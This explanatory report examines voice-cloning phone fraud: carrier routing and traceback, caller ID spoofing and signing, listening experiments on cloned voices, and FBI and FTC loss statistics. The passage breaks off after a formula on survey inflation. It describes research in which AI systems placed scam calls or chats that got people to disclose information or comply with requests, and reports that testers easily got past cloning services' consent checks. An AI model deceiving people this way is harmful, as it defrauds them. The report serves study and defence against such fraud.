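# Voice Cloning Fraud and the Record of Telephone Network Defences

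## How does a scam call reach its target, and who handles it on the way?

Voice cloning software uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. Phone fraudsters were posing as tax officials, bank staff and relatives in trouble long before they had software to help them. A cloned voice makes the caller sound familiar, but the scam still depends on how the call enters the telephone network, which number the phone displays and which companies pass the call along. Governments and phone companies have spent years building defences into that network, mostly with human callers and recorded messages in mind.

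*Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, July 2026) reports guilty pleas from four men who had worked for call centres in the Dominican Republic. An English-speaking employee known as an "opener" rang an elderly American and pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident. A "closer" then rang as the grandchild's lawyer and asked for money. Investigators identified over 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and more than $5 million in losses. The callers worked from scripts, and prosecutors did not describe any use of synthetic voices.

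### The route of a call

Suppose a centre like that one rings a house in Massachusetts. It might well buy its phone service from an internet calling firm, which carries speech as data and places calls anywhere cheaply. That firm is the originating carrier. It usually has no direct connection to the victim's phone company, so it hands the call to an intermediate carrier, which may hand it to another. The call enters the US through a gateway carrier. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), defines this as the US-based intermediate carrier that takes a call directly from a foreign one. The call may then pass through more intermediate carriers before it reaches the terminating carrier, the victim's own phone company, which makes the phone ring.

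Each carrier that handles a call chooses the next one based on price, maintenance and its contracts, and the choice can change from moment to moment (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, *Jäger*, 2024). Nobody plans the whole route. The Industry Traceback Group (2025), through which the US phone industry traces suspect calls, reported an average of 4.9 hops between carriers in its 2024 traces.

Each company that handles a call can see little about it. Every carrier bills the one before it, so it keeps a record of when the call came, the caller's claimed number, the number called, and the carriers immediately before and after it. Only the originating carrier knows anything more about the caller. The victim's phone company has the best reason to protect the victim but is the least able to identify the caller. It can, however, notice when one number calls thousands of its customers in an afternoon.

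The billing records make traceback possible. An investigator gives the terminating carrier the time of the call and the two numbers, and asks which company handed over the call. The investigator then asks that company the same question, and continues until they reach the originating carrier or can trace the call no further. The method works only if each carrier answers truthfully. The Industry Traceback Group reported a growing number of carriers claiming that they could not find the traced call on their networks, and others that had used a real carrier's name as their own or registered a lookalike web domain.

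Carriers also have a commercial reason not to examine their traffic closely. Numeracle, which has an interest in the matter because it sells caller-identity services, told the regulator that originating carriers earn money by the volume of their traffic, whatever its quality. US rules are meant to counter this incentive. The originating carrier must check the callers it serves, under a know-your-customer rule, and every carrier must check the companies whose traffic it accepts, under a know-your-upstream-provider rule. Carriers must also refuse calls from any company without a filing in a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, which held filings from 10,872 carriers in April 2026, according to the FCC.

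### When a foreign call looks domestic

Many foreign scam calls may never pass through a gateway carrier, which seems the natural place to stop them. In May 2024 the FCC publicly named a robocall group, "Royal Tiger", which it said operated in India, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. One of the group's companies was PZ Telecommunication, a Californian firm with offices in Anaheim and Mumbai, according to the FCC. A caller in India who buys service from such a firm can appear in the records as the customer of an American originating carrier.

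This makes the statistics on origin hard to interpret. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a software vendor's summary of the Industry Traceback Group's data, puts the share of traces that ended abroad at about 50% in 2020 and under 10% in 2025. Those figures rely on each carrier's own statement of its country. According to research cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a large share of illegal robocalls, possibly most, start overseas. Both could be right, since a trace ends at a carrier and the caller may be in another country.

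Criminals have also changed their equipment. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), given to a House subcommittee by a telecoms lawyer who helped set up the traceback group, describes two methods that make calls look local. In one, the caller breaks into a business's internal phone system and dials out from there. The other uses a SIM box, a device holding many SIM cards, which feeds calls into an American mobile network as if they came from ordinary local phones. SIM boxes apparently cost more to run than internet calling, so Rupy suggests that criminals may have turned to them because their other calls were no longer getting through. Someone in the country also has to house the SIM box, and the police can arrest that person.

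### Why the displayed number proves nothing

The caller's side, not the network, supplies the number shown on caller ID, and the carriers along the route pass it on. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, trace this weakness to the two main protocols for setting up calls: Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which dates from the 1970s, and the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which internet calls use. Neither has a built-in check on the calling number, because engineers assumed that only trusted carriers would connect to one another. That assumption was reasonable for a few large telephone companies, but not for thousands of firms, some of which have little more than a website and a rented server.

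Spoofing means making a call display a number other than the one it comes from, and it takes little skill. The Iowa Attorney General's *Caller ID Spoofing* warns consumers about services that let a caller type in any name and number, from anywhere in the world. Some callers choose a number with the victim's area code, while others use the published number of a bank or government agency. US prosecutors charged 11 Dominican citizens over call centres much like those in the Boston case. Commsrisk, a trade news site, reported that the calls from the supposed grandchildren had displayed false information to make them appear to come from the United States.

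Much spoofing is legal. A doctor ringing from a personal phone may show the surgery's number, a company may show its freephone line on every call its staff make, and a shelter for victims of domestic violence may hide its number. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids misleading caller ID only where the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A carrier cannot tell from a call record what the caller intends, and it cannot reject every call whose displayed number differs from the line in use without also cutting off hospitals and businesses.

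### Internet networks and older equipment

To counter false caller ID, the originating carrier can vouch for the number and attach that statement to the call. US and Canadian carriers do this under STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for cryptographically signing caller ID. Whether the signature reaches the receiving carrier depends on the kind of network in between.

On an internet-protocol network, the SIP text message that sets up a call carries the signature in an extra field. Older networks set up calls with SS7 over dedicated circuits and have nowhere to put the signature. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two routes between the same pair of carriers. On one route every link uses SIP, and the signature can arrive intact. On the other, a carrier in the middle converts the call for an older link, and the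 signature is lost. A call with the same caller, number and original signature can therefore reach the terminating carrier signed or unsigned, depending on which route was cheaper or more reliable that day.

Even a modern carrier can lose the signature. An internet router forwards the packets it receives, but a phone carrier typically ends the incoming call session and starts a new one so that it can apply its own routing and billing. The new session often leaves out information the carrier doesn't use.

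Old equipment is now uncommon at the customer's end. In June 2024, the FCC counted 18 million traditional switched lines among 471 million retail phone connections in the United States. But old equipment remains in links between carriers, and one such link is enough to stop a call's caller ID authentication from reaching the next carrier.

### Recordings, live callers and cloned voices

The terms "robocall", "scam call" and "AI call" describe different features of a call, though people often use them interchangeably. A defence that works against one kind of call may be useless against another.

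In a mass robocall, an automatic dialler calls a long list of numbers and plays a recording to whoever answers. Many of these calls are lawful and welcome, such as a school announcing that it will close for snow. The fraudulent ones are repetitive, so they are easy to recognise in bulk. Altwlkany and colleagues set up more than 100,000 phone numbers as bait for nine months, and found that the 839 robocall transcripts they published belonged to 28 campaigns.

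A live scam call has a person at the other end, like the openers and closers in the Boston case. The caller may dial only a handful of chosen targets a day and change the story as the victim responds, so there is no recording to match and no burst of traffic to notice. The Industry Traceback Group traced 1,408 such calls in 2024, up from 607 the year before, while its robocall traces fell from 3,737 to 3,606. These numbers partly reflect the group's decision to pay more attention to live scams, but Rupy also describes a move from mass calling towards targeted live calls.

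"Cloned" describes only the voice, not how the caller dialled or how many people the call reached. A mass robocall can play a cloned voice. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received recorded calls that imitated President Joe Biden and displayed the number of a former state party official. A live caller can also use a cloned voice, either by talking through voice-changing software or by playing a few cloned sentences from a "grandson" before a human "lawyer" takes over. The Federal Trade Commission has warned of calls that sound like a relative in an emergency or a boss asking for bank details. Software can now also hold the whole conversation in an artificial voice, cloned or not, without a recording or a human caller.

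The FCC defines a robocall as a call that comes from an autodialler or contains a recorded or artificial voice. A single call to a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice therefore counts as a robocall, though on the network it looks like any other private call. The same call from a human mimic who dialled by hand would not count. Robocall counts mostly measure mass calling, so they could fall steeply while targeted calls like these multiplied.

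### Who polices the calls

In the United States, the FCC regulates the carriers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues deceptive sellers and scammers, runs the National Do Not Call Registry and collects fraud reports from consumers. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has taken complaints from victims since 2000. The Department of Justice prosecutes criminal cases and must sue to collect any FCC fine that a robocaller doesn't pay.

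Besides the Truth in Caller ID Act, two statutes matter most. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts autodialled calls and calls with recorded or artificial voices, generally by requiring the called person's consent. The TRACED Act of 2019 made the FCC require caller ID signing, assigned traceback to a single industry group and raised the penalties for illegal robocalls.

### The three steps of a phone fraud

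A scam caller has to reach the victim, be believed and get paid, whatever story or voice they use. The Boston defendants organised the payment as thoroughly as the persuasion. Their callers told victims to hand packages of cash to rideshare drivers, who delivered them to nearby "runners" without knowing what was inside. The runners paid the money into accounts in the names of purported businesses or passed it on by hand, and launderers moved it to the Dominican Republic. The centre often then rang the same victim again with a new complication.

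| Step | What the caller needs | Defences that attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the victim | A carrier that will take the call, and a way past the filters | Checks on customers and upstream carriers; the Robocall Mitigation Database; blocking of spoofed calls at the border; call analytics, which score calls by their pattern; traceback and prosecution; making carriers liable for losses |
| Be believed | A plausible number, story and voice | Caller ID signing; spam labels and verified business names on the screen; voice-clone detectors; scam warnings during the call; a family password, or hanging up and ringing back |
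| Get paid | A way to move money out of the victim's reach | Bank checks and delays on unusual payments; making banks liable for losses; arrests of couriers and launderers |

Some defences work on more than one step. Caller ID signing is meant to make a spoofed number less believable, but terminating carriers also feed the result into their analytics, which may block the call before the phone rings. Traceback comes too late for anyone who has already paid, but it helps by getting the caller cut off from a carrier before the next attempt.

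Voice cloning mainly helps scammers be believed. Artificial speech can also help them reach more people, since it lets a gang call in languages that none of its members speak. The Congressional Research Service points out that a signature, which attests to the number, cannot show whether the voice on the connected call is artificial. In a scheme like the Dominican one, a clone would take over the opener's part. The closer, who plays the lawyer, wouldn't need one because the victim has never heard the lawyer's voice.

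## How convincing is a cloned voice over the phone?

For the opener's call in a scheme like the Boston one, a cloned voice would have to convince a grandparent that they were hearing their own grandson. Experiments suggest that ordinary commercial software can now produce a good enough copy at least some of the time. But most people in those experiments were calm, knew they were taking part in research and had never met the person whose voice they heard.

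### How software copies a voice

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a paper on deepfakes, describes the two main parts of a cloning system. An encoder captures the characteristics of a voice from a recording, and a decoder generates new speech with those characteristics. Developers train the system in advance on recordings of many people, so it has already learned how voices vary and needs only a short sample of a new one.

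The encoder turns the sample into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two recordings of one person should give similar lists, even if the words are different. To compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, engineers usually treat each as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Speaker-recognition software compares voices by representing each as an arrow and measuring how closely the arrows' directions match. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used such a program, which describes each voice with 192 numbers, to find the closest match for each of 220 speakers. The matched voices had an average similarity of 0.6.

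To clone a voice, the decoder takes the embedding and the words to be spoken, and generates audio that fits both. Barrington and colleagues cloned their 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using each person's responses to only two prompts. The fake Biden message to New Hampshire voters came from the same service, and the man who made the recording received $150. Barrington and colleagues say ElevenLabs offered cloning for as little as $5 a month.

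A scammer can use a cloned voice in several ways. With text-to-speech, they type a sentence and the software speaks it in that voice. This suits a recorded message or a few prepared lines, but typing is slow for a conversation. With live voice conversion, the scammer talks and the software changes the sound of their voice while keeping their words and timing. Their accent and turns of phrase may still give them away. An AI agent replaces the human caller. Typically, one program turns the victim's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program speaks it.

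The main listening experiments with cloned voices used text-to-speech. There is much less evidence on live voice conversion, even though it is the method that would let a human scammer improvise in someone else's voice.

### Does the clone sound like the right person?

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of short clips to 304 people recruited online and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. The median listener gave that answer for 83% of these pairs and for 100% of the pairs with two real clips of one person. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the median was only 11%, which suggests that listeners weren't simply agreeing to everything.

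Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, got a lower figure from a larger test. Their 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 American public figures with clones from another commercial system, and judged the two voices to be the same person only 59% of the time. But they also matched two real recordings of one person only 69% of the time, perhaps because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, whereas the speakers in the earlier test had all used the same recording website. The clones were therefore accepted less often than real recordings by ten percentage points, compared with a gap of about 17 points between the medians in the earlier test, so the two results are closer than "80%" and "59%" suggest.

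Some clones were also much better than others. For about a quarter of Tang and Groh's 400 clones, most listeners heard a different person from the one cloned. A scammer who noticed the poor likeness would have no reason to use them, so the average probably understates what a careful scammer could achieve.

In one respect, a clone can pass more easily on a phone call than in these tests. The test listeners heard the real voice seconds before the copy, while a grandmother has only her memory of her grandson's voice, and the caller has already claimed to be him.

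### When the listener knows the voice

However, a clone that fools a stranger might fail with a relative who has listened to the real voice for years. In Tang and Groh's experiment, 78% of the judgments came from people who couldn't correctly name the speaker, and Barrington's listeners heard members of the public. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, point out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends.

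*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) gives this idea some support, though it concerns artificial characters rather than phone calls. Participants often recognised a familiar voice and then compared it with the original speaker, which may have made the mismatches stand out.

But familiarity with a speaker doesn't always protect listeners. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies of how well people detect fake speech. In one of them, Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom the listeners knew, and the listeners correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. Knowing a professor is not the same as knowing a grandson, so the result may not hold for relatives.

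*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the real crime. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person lent their voice for cloning and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from the first person's number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, and participants in both roles thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable success rate. Because the calls combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, the result also doesn't show how much the clone contributed.

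The number displayed on the recipient's phone may matter a good deal. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, which predates the current cloning services, reports an experiment in which researchers made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them. A spoofed caller ID significantly increased the chance that someone would reveal their Social Security number.

### Can people hear that a machine is speaking?

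A listener might think a voice sounds like the grandson's and still notice something artificial about it. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 300 people, who heard one clip at a time and labelled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

Lavan and colleagues found even less difference between cloned and real voices. They cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each, and asked 50 British listeners to tell the clones from recordings of the real speakers. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a second experiment with 50 more people, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners judged only about 40% of voices to be human when the same company's software had generated them without copying anyone, so copying a real person seems to make a synthetic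 voice more realistic.

The researchers had made the task hard by discarding clips with obvious faults and editing breaths and background noise out of both the real and the fake recordings. Such percentages also depend on the other voices in the test. Listeners called the real voices human 81% of the time when the fakes were invented voices, but only 62% when the fakes were clones.

That doubt about real voices may be growing. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems, mixed with real recordings. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and players spotted 61.3% of them. The players were volunteers and mostly young, and Müller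 also works for Resemble AI, which sells cloning software. However, the commercial figure is very close to Barrington's.

Scam scripts don't seem to help people recognise artificial voices either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the speaker was human or artificial only 37.5% of the time. The poor score may reflect the particular voices more than listeners' general ability, since the clips used just two human speakers and two artificial ones. None of the voices imitated anyone the listeners knew.

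An accuracy of 60% to 70% is less useful on the phone than it sounds, because nearly all calls in a familiar voice are genuine. Suppose one such call in 100 used a clone, which is surely far too high, and the listener was as accurate as those in Barrington's study. Out of 10,000 calls, the listener would correctly suspect 61 of the 100 clones and wrongly suspect over 3,200 of the 9,900 real callers. Fewer than one suspicion in 50 would be right, so a listener who hung up whenever they suspected a clone would nearly always be hanging up on a real caller.

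Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players, who were told the right answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't improve their judgments.

Barrington and colleagues found that people judged clips more accurately when the speech was longer and less scripted, and suggested keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. The advice is plausible, but their listeners heard only recordings, and a follow-up with 30 people couldn't separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

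### Fear, age and the phone line

People in tests like these give the voice their full attention. Barrington and colleagues expect real victims to pay less attention and be easier to fool, but the few attempts to test this haven't found that effect. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and found that it didn't generally make them worse at spotting the clones. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried to influence the emotions of 47 listeners before they marked the suspicious parts of recordings. This had no overall effect on accuracy, although the listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech anyway. Neither experiment came close to reproducing the shock of hearing that a grandson is in jail, which would be hard to do ethically.

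Another gap in the evidence is older listeners. Barrington's listeners were 35 on average, and even the oldest, at 77, was younger than the average victim in the Boston case. Lavan's listeners were all 65 or younger. Neither Barrington nor Müller and Choong found that accuracy fell with age, but Müller and Choong analysed only players aged 18 to 49.

Studies that looked for an age difference more directly have found one. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), older players in the 2021 version of Müller's game were easier to fool than younger ones. Lavan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Herrmann in which older adults were less sensitive to the signs of AI speech and found it more natural. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* links this lower sensitivity to how older people process prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, rather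 than to how well they hear, and if that is right, a hearing aid wouldn't solve the problem.

A traditional phone line also carries less detail than Lavan and colleagues' clips, with 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second compared with 22,050. Losing that detail could hide a clone's faults, and a poor connection gives the caller an excuse for sounding odd, but the loss could also remove some of what makes a relative's voice recognisable. The main clone experiments didn't put their clips through a phone line, so the size of the effect is unknown, but on balance it seems likely to favour the scammer.

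### What happens when AI makes the call

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) was an early test of whether software could manage an entire scam phone conversation. Vishing, short for voice phishing, is the use of phone calls to trick people out of information or money. The paper's system, ViKing, used publicly available AI tools to call 240 people who had agreed to take part in an experiment. Of these, 52% gave it sensitive information, about 63% found the conversation realistic, and 68% found the caller credible. Each successful call cost between $0.38 and $1.13.

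Warnings reduced the share of participants who disclosed information, from 77% among those who weren't told about the risks to 33% among those who received the strongest warning. The experiment measured what people would tell a machine posing as a stranger, not whether they would mistake it for a relative. The system is also old by late 2026 standards.

In 2026, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues reported a much larger study, though without live calls, in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They gave each of 4,100 US adults one recording or transcript and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. The scenarios ranged from a card company's security call to a call from a sister in distress, who spoke in a cloned voice. Across all the scams, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 36.1% for the cloned sister.

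The second figure can't be attributed to cloning alone, because the story changed along with the voice. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, reports that a human voice asking for a charitable donation reached 32.6%, and a human caller in a scenario about a grandmother and the police reached 24.1%. How persuasive people found the caller predicted their answers better than whether the voice sounded human. The participants also weren't listening to their own sister. A clone of someone they loved might have been more convincing, or they might have noticed that it was wrong. People who answered "unsure" in a survey would not necessarily have handed over money.

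The same researchers argue that the main danger lies in cost. They estimate that a human scammer on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems they tested would make between $1 and $3. The software would still have to make calls nonstop for at least 226 days to recover its development cost. The comparison with American wages also favours AI, since the Boston defendants' callers worked in the Dominican Republic, and many other scam centres operate where labour is cheap. AI calling may be profitable, but these figures don't show that it is already more profitable than using human callers.

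Software may have a further advantage in scams that need patience. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, participants chatted by text with a human and an AI partner. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, a significantly higher share than complied with the human's. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The result applies only partly to phone calls, because in text there was no voice that could reveal the machine.

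### Who checks that the speaker agreed?

Most of these experiments relied on commercial services that anyone can use. In 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested whether six of them would stop a customer from cloning someone's voice without permission. Its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four failed to take basic steps. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the customer to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice.

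The other two asked for more. Resemble AI required a recording made on the spot, but NBC Miami reported that the testers easily got round this. Descript required a spoken consent statement, the only check of the six that NBC considered even somewhat effective, but Consumer Reports got past that too. A tick-box may help a company in a legal dispute, but it does not stop someone who is willing to commit fraud.

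Stricter consent checks would cover only companies that offer voice cloning online. Many of the systems in Müller and Choong's 2026 experiment are open-source models, which people can run on their own computers without an account. Players spotted 65.9% of the fakes from the type of model that dominates open-source speech software, compared with 61.3% of those from commercial services. A scammer who failed a company's consent check could switch to an open-source model and lose little realism.

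## How much phone fraud uses cloned voices?

A scammer can get a cloned voice for a few dollars, but nobody counts the calls that use one. The nearest official figure comes from the FBI, which labelled about 2% of the complaints it received in 2025 as related to AI of any kind. Surveys by call-protection companies suggest that 25% to 30% of Americans receive a call each year that uses a deepfake, a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice. The FBI's figure may well miss many cases of voice cloning, while the surveys probably greatly overstate how common it is.

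### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of about $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). It didn't use this label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
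|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence, including family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints, including types not shown | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

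Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and most of it probably has little to do with phone calls. According to the FBI, investment fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of conversations with potential victims, and use fake videos and voices of celebrities to promote investment clubs. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payment. For this type of fraud, the FBI mentions AI-written emails first and cloned voices only as a further possibility.

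The voice on a call probably matters more in the other four types of fraud than in investment fraud. Victims lost $6.9 billion to those four types, of which about $76 million was labelled AI-related. Even if all of those AI-related losses involved a cloned voice, clones would have played a part in only about 1.1% of the total.

The FBI's breakdown is incomplete, which weakens that calculation. According to the report, each complaint has one crime type, yet the AI figures by crime type add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. That leaves nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million unassigned, with no explanation in the chapter on AI. If all the unassigned money belonged to those four types, the share would rise to about 2.5%.

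The report puts losses to family-emergency scams, which the FBI calls "distress" scams, at just over $5 million. These scams belong to the romance and confidence category, so the $5 million is presumably part of the $19 million. The FBI describes cloning as the method but doesn't say that every victim in the total heard a clone, although iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* presents the whole $5 million as losses to cloned voices.

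The sum is also small. The Boston scheme alone took about as much, apparently without synthetic voices. Either family-emergency scams involving AI are still uncommon, or very few of their victims complain to the FBI, or both.

### How a complaint gets the AI label

The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI. It doesn't require a recording or any test of the voice, so the count depends heavily on what victims believed and chose to mention.

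This could easily lead to an undercount. A grandmother who discovers that her grandson was never in jail may report only that a man pretended to be him. She might think the voice sounded like his because the caller was a good actor or because she was panicking. The FBI similarly thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved.

The label can also include cases with no cloned voice. Some victims will blame AI when a person did the impersonation. Others may mention AI only because the scammer was selling a worthless "AI trading" program, which would count as a reference to AI even if a person had made every call.

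Only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, according to research cited in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) tried to correct for this underreporting by multiplying the FBI's totals by about seven, and estimated AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That estimate assumes that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims do, and it multiplies any labelling errors along with the genuine cases.

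Adjusting for underreporting by multiplying all fraud figures by the same factor leaves AI's share unchanged. Low reporting could hide the fact that cloned voices were used in a large share of fraud only if victims of cloned-voice fraud were much less likely to complain than other victims, or rarely mentioned AI when they did.

Simply adding the federal agencies' totals would not give a better count. Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress in *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office, that agencies have no common definition of a scam and no government-wide estimate of losses. The FTC's database also includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre, so the two overlap.

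### How much fraud starts with a phone call?

FTC figures show how much fraud begins by phone, whether or not the voice is cloned. The FTC announced that it received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, nearly a third of all fraud reports, with reported losses of $3.5 billion. About four in five people who reported these scams lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). Those figures imply an average loss of roughly $17,500 among people who lost money, so a minority of very large losses must make up most of the total.

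Reported imposter losses have nearly tripled since 2020, as voice cloning became cheap, but the FTC gives other causes for the growth in fraud. The FTC (2026) told consumers that reports of government impersonation rose 40% in 2025, partly because of messages about unpaid road tolls. Those scams arrive as texts and need no voice. In its testimony, the FTC attributed the growth in losses from all kinds of fraud largely to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

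The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) covers how scammers first made contact in all types of fraud. Among people who reported losing money in 2025, 31% said the scam began on a website or app, 28% on social media, 11% with a phone call, 10% by email and 7% by text. Losses that began on social media grew from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025.

Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) reports that scams that began with a phone call cost $1.1 billion, the same as those that began on websites and apps. There were about a third as many loss reports for phone scams, so the average loss was about three times as high. Phone calls were also the costliest form of contact for people aged 80 and over, the age group of many of the Boston victims.

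The FBI's $5 million figure for family-emergency scams is less than 0.5% of that $1.1 billion. The comparison is rough because the two agencies collect their data differently, and it leaves out any cloned voices used in other kinds of phone fraud.

The ranking of contact methods depends on who is asked. The Better Business Bureau (BBB, 2026) lists phone calls first among the contact methods people reported to its scam tracker. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults from a panel it recruits mostly by dialling random phone numbers. Of the scams that cost respondents' households money in 2025, 15% began with a phone call, just behind the 17% that began with a purchase on a website.

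Gallup also found that 45% of scams involved phone calls. A scam that starts with a Facebook post can move to the phone later, so the figures for first contact understate how often scammers talk to their victims.

### Did one in four Americans receive a deepfake call?

That claim comes from *State of the Call 2026* (2026), a survey announcement by Hiya, which sells spam filtering to carriers and voice-clone detectors to businesses. Hiya surveyed more than 12,000 people in the United States, Canada and four European countries. In the announcement, Hiya doesn't state how many were American or how it recruited them.

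It doesn't give the wording of the question either. Hiya's blog post *AI is making voice fraud worse, both in volume and in targeting* describes a deepfake call as one in which scammers clone the voice of someone the victim recognises. If respondents didn't see that definition before answering, some may have counted any call with a robotic voice.

Even with a clear definition, most people would have no way of knowing whether a caller's voice was cloned. Listeners in experiments often confused clones with real voices, although they knew that some of the voices were fake. Someone who gets a suspicious call from a supposed grandson and then rings the real one learns that the caller was an impostor, but not whether the impostor cloned the grandson's voice.

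Hiya benefits from a high number. In its announcement, it warns carriers that 38% of subscribers are likely to switch if they feel unprotected from AI scams, and its chief executive urges carriers to build AI into their networks. Hiya also adds the one in four Americans who reported a deepfake call to the 24% who weren't sure they could recognise one, and concludes that the problem affects nearly half the population, though being unsure isn't evidence of having received such a call.

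An earlier edition of the survey gave figures that are hard to believe. *Deepfake phone calls*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that a quarter of UK consumers told Hiya they had received a deepfake call in the past year. Two in five of those had been scammed, and a third lost money, with Hiya putting the average loss at £13,342. The UK has roughly 55 million adults, so even if only a third of those scammed lost money, about 1.8 million people would have lost a total of £24 billion. That is nearly half of Gallup's $68 billion estimate for all scams in the United States, which has about five times as many people.

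The claim has also changed as others repeated it. The Which? headline turned a quarter of consumers into a quarter of scam calls, which is a different quantity. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states as fact that such calls have targeted one in four Americans. A reader who found all three might take them for separate evidence, but they are all based on Hiya's surveys.

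Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,614 US adults, though Truecaller sells a caller-identification app and has a similar commercial interest. In the survey, 29.7% said they had received a deepfake call imitating a relative, a celebrity or a public figure. But 24.8% also said they had lost money to a scam in the past year, about four times the 6% in Gallup's survey. The questions differed, but a gap that wide suggests Truecaller's respondents were unusual or answered "yes" too readily.

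Among Truecaller's respondents who had lost money, 53% reported a deepfake call, compared with 22% of those whom scammers had targeted without success. Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report* takes this as a sign that AI makes scams work. That may be right, but people who have lost money also have more reason to look for an explanation, and blaming a perfect imitation is less embarrassing than admitting they were careless.

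### How wrong answers inflate a survey of a rare event

Suppose that 1% of adults received a cloned-voice call last year. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 10 of them. If all 10 correctly answer "yes", and 5% of the other 990 also answer "yes" because they misremember, misunderstand the question or click carelessly, there would be about 50 wrong "yes" answers and 10 correct ones. The survey result would be about 6%, six times the true figure.

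In general, if *p* is the true share, *s* the proportion of real recipients who answer "yes" and *f* the proportion of everyone else who wrongly does so:

reported share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

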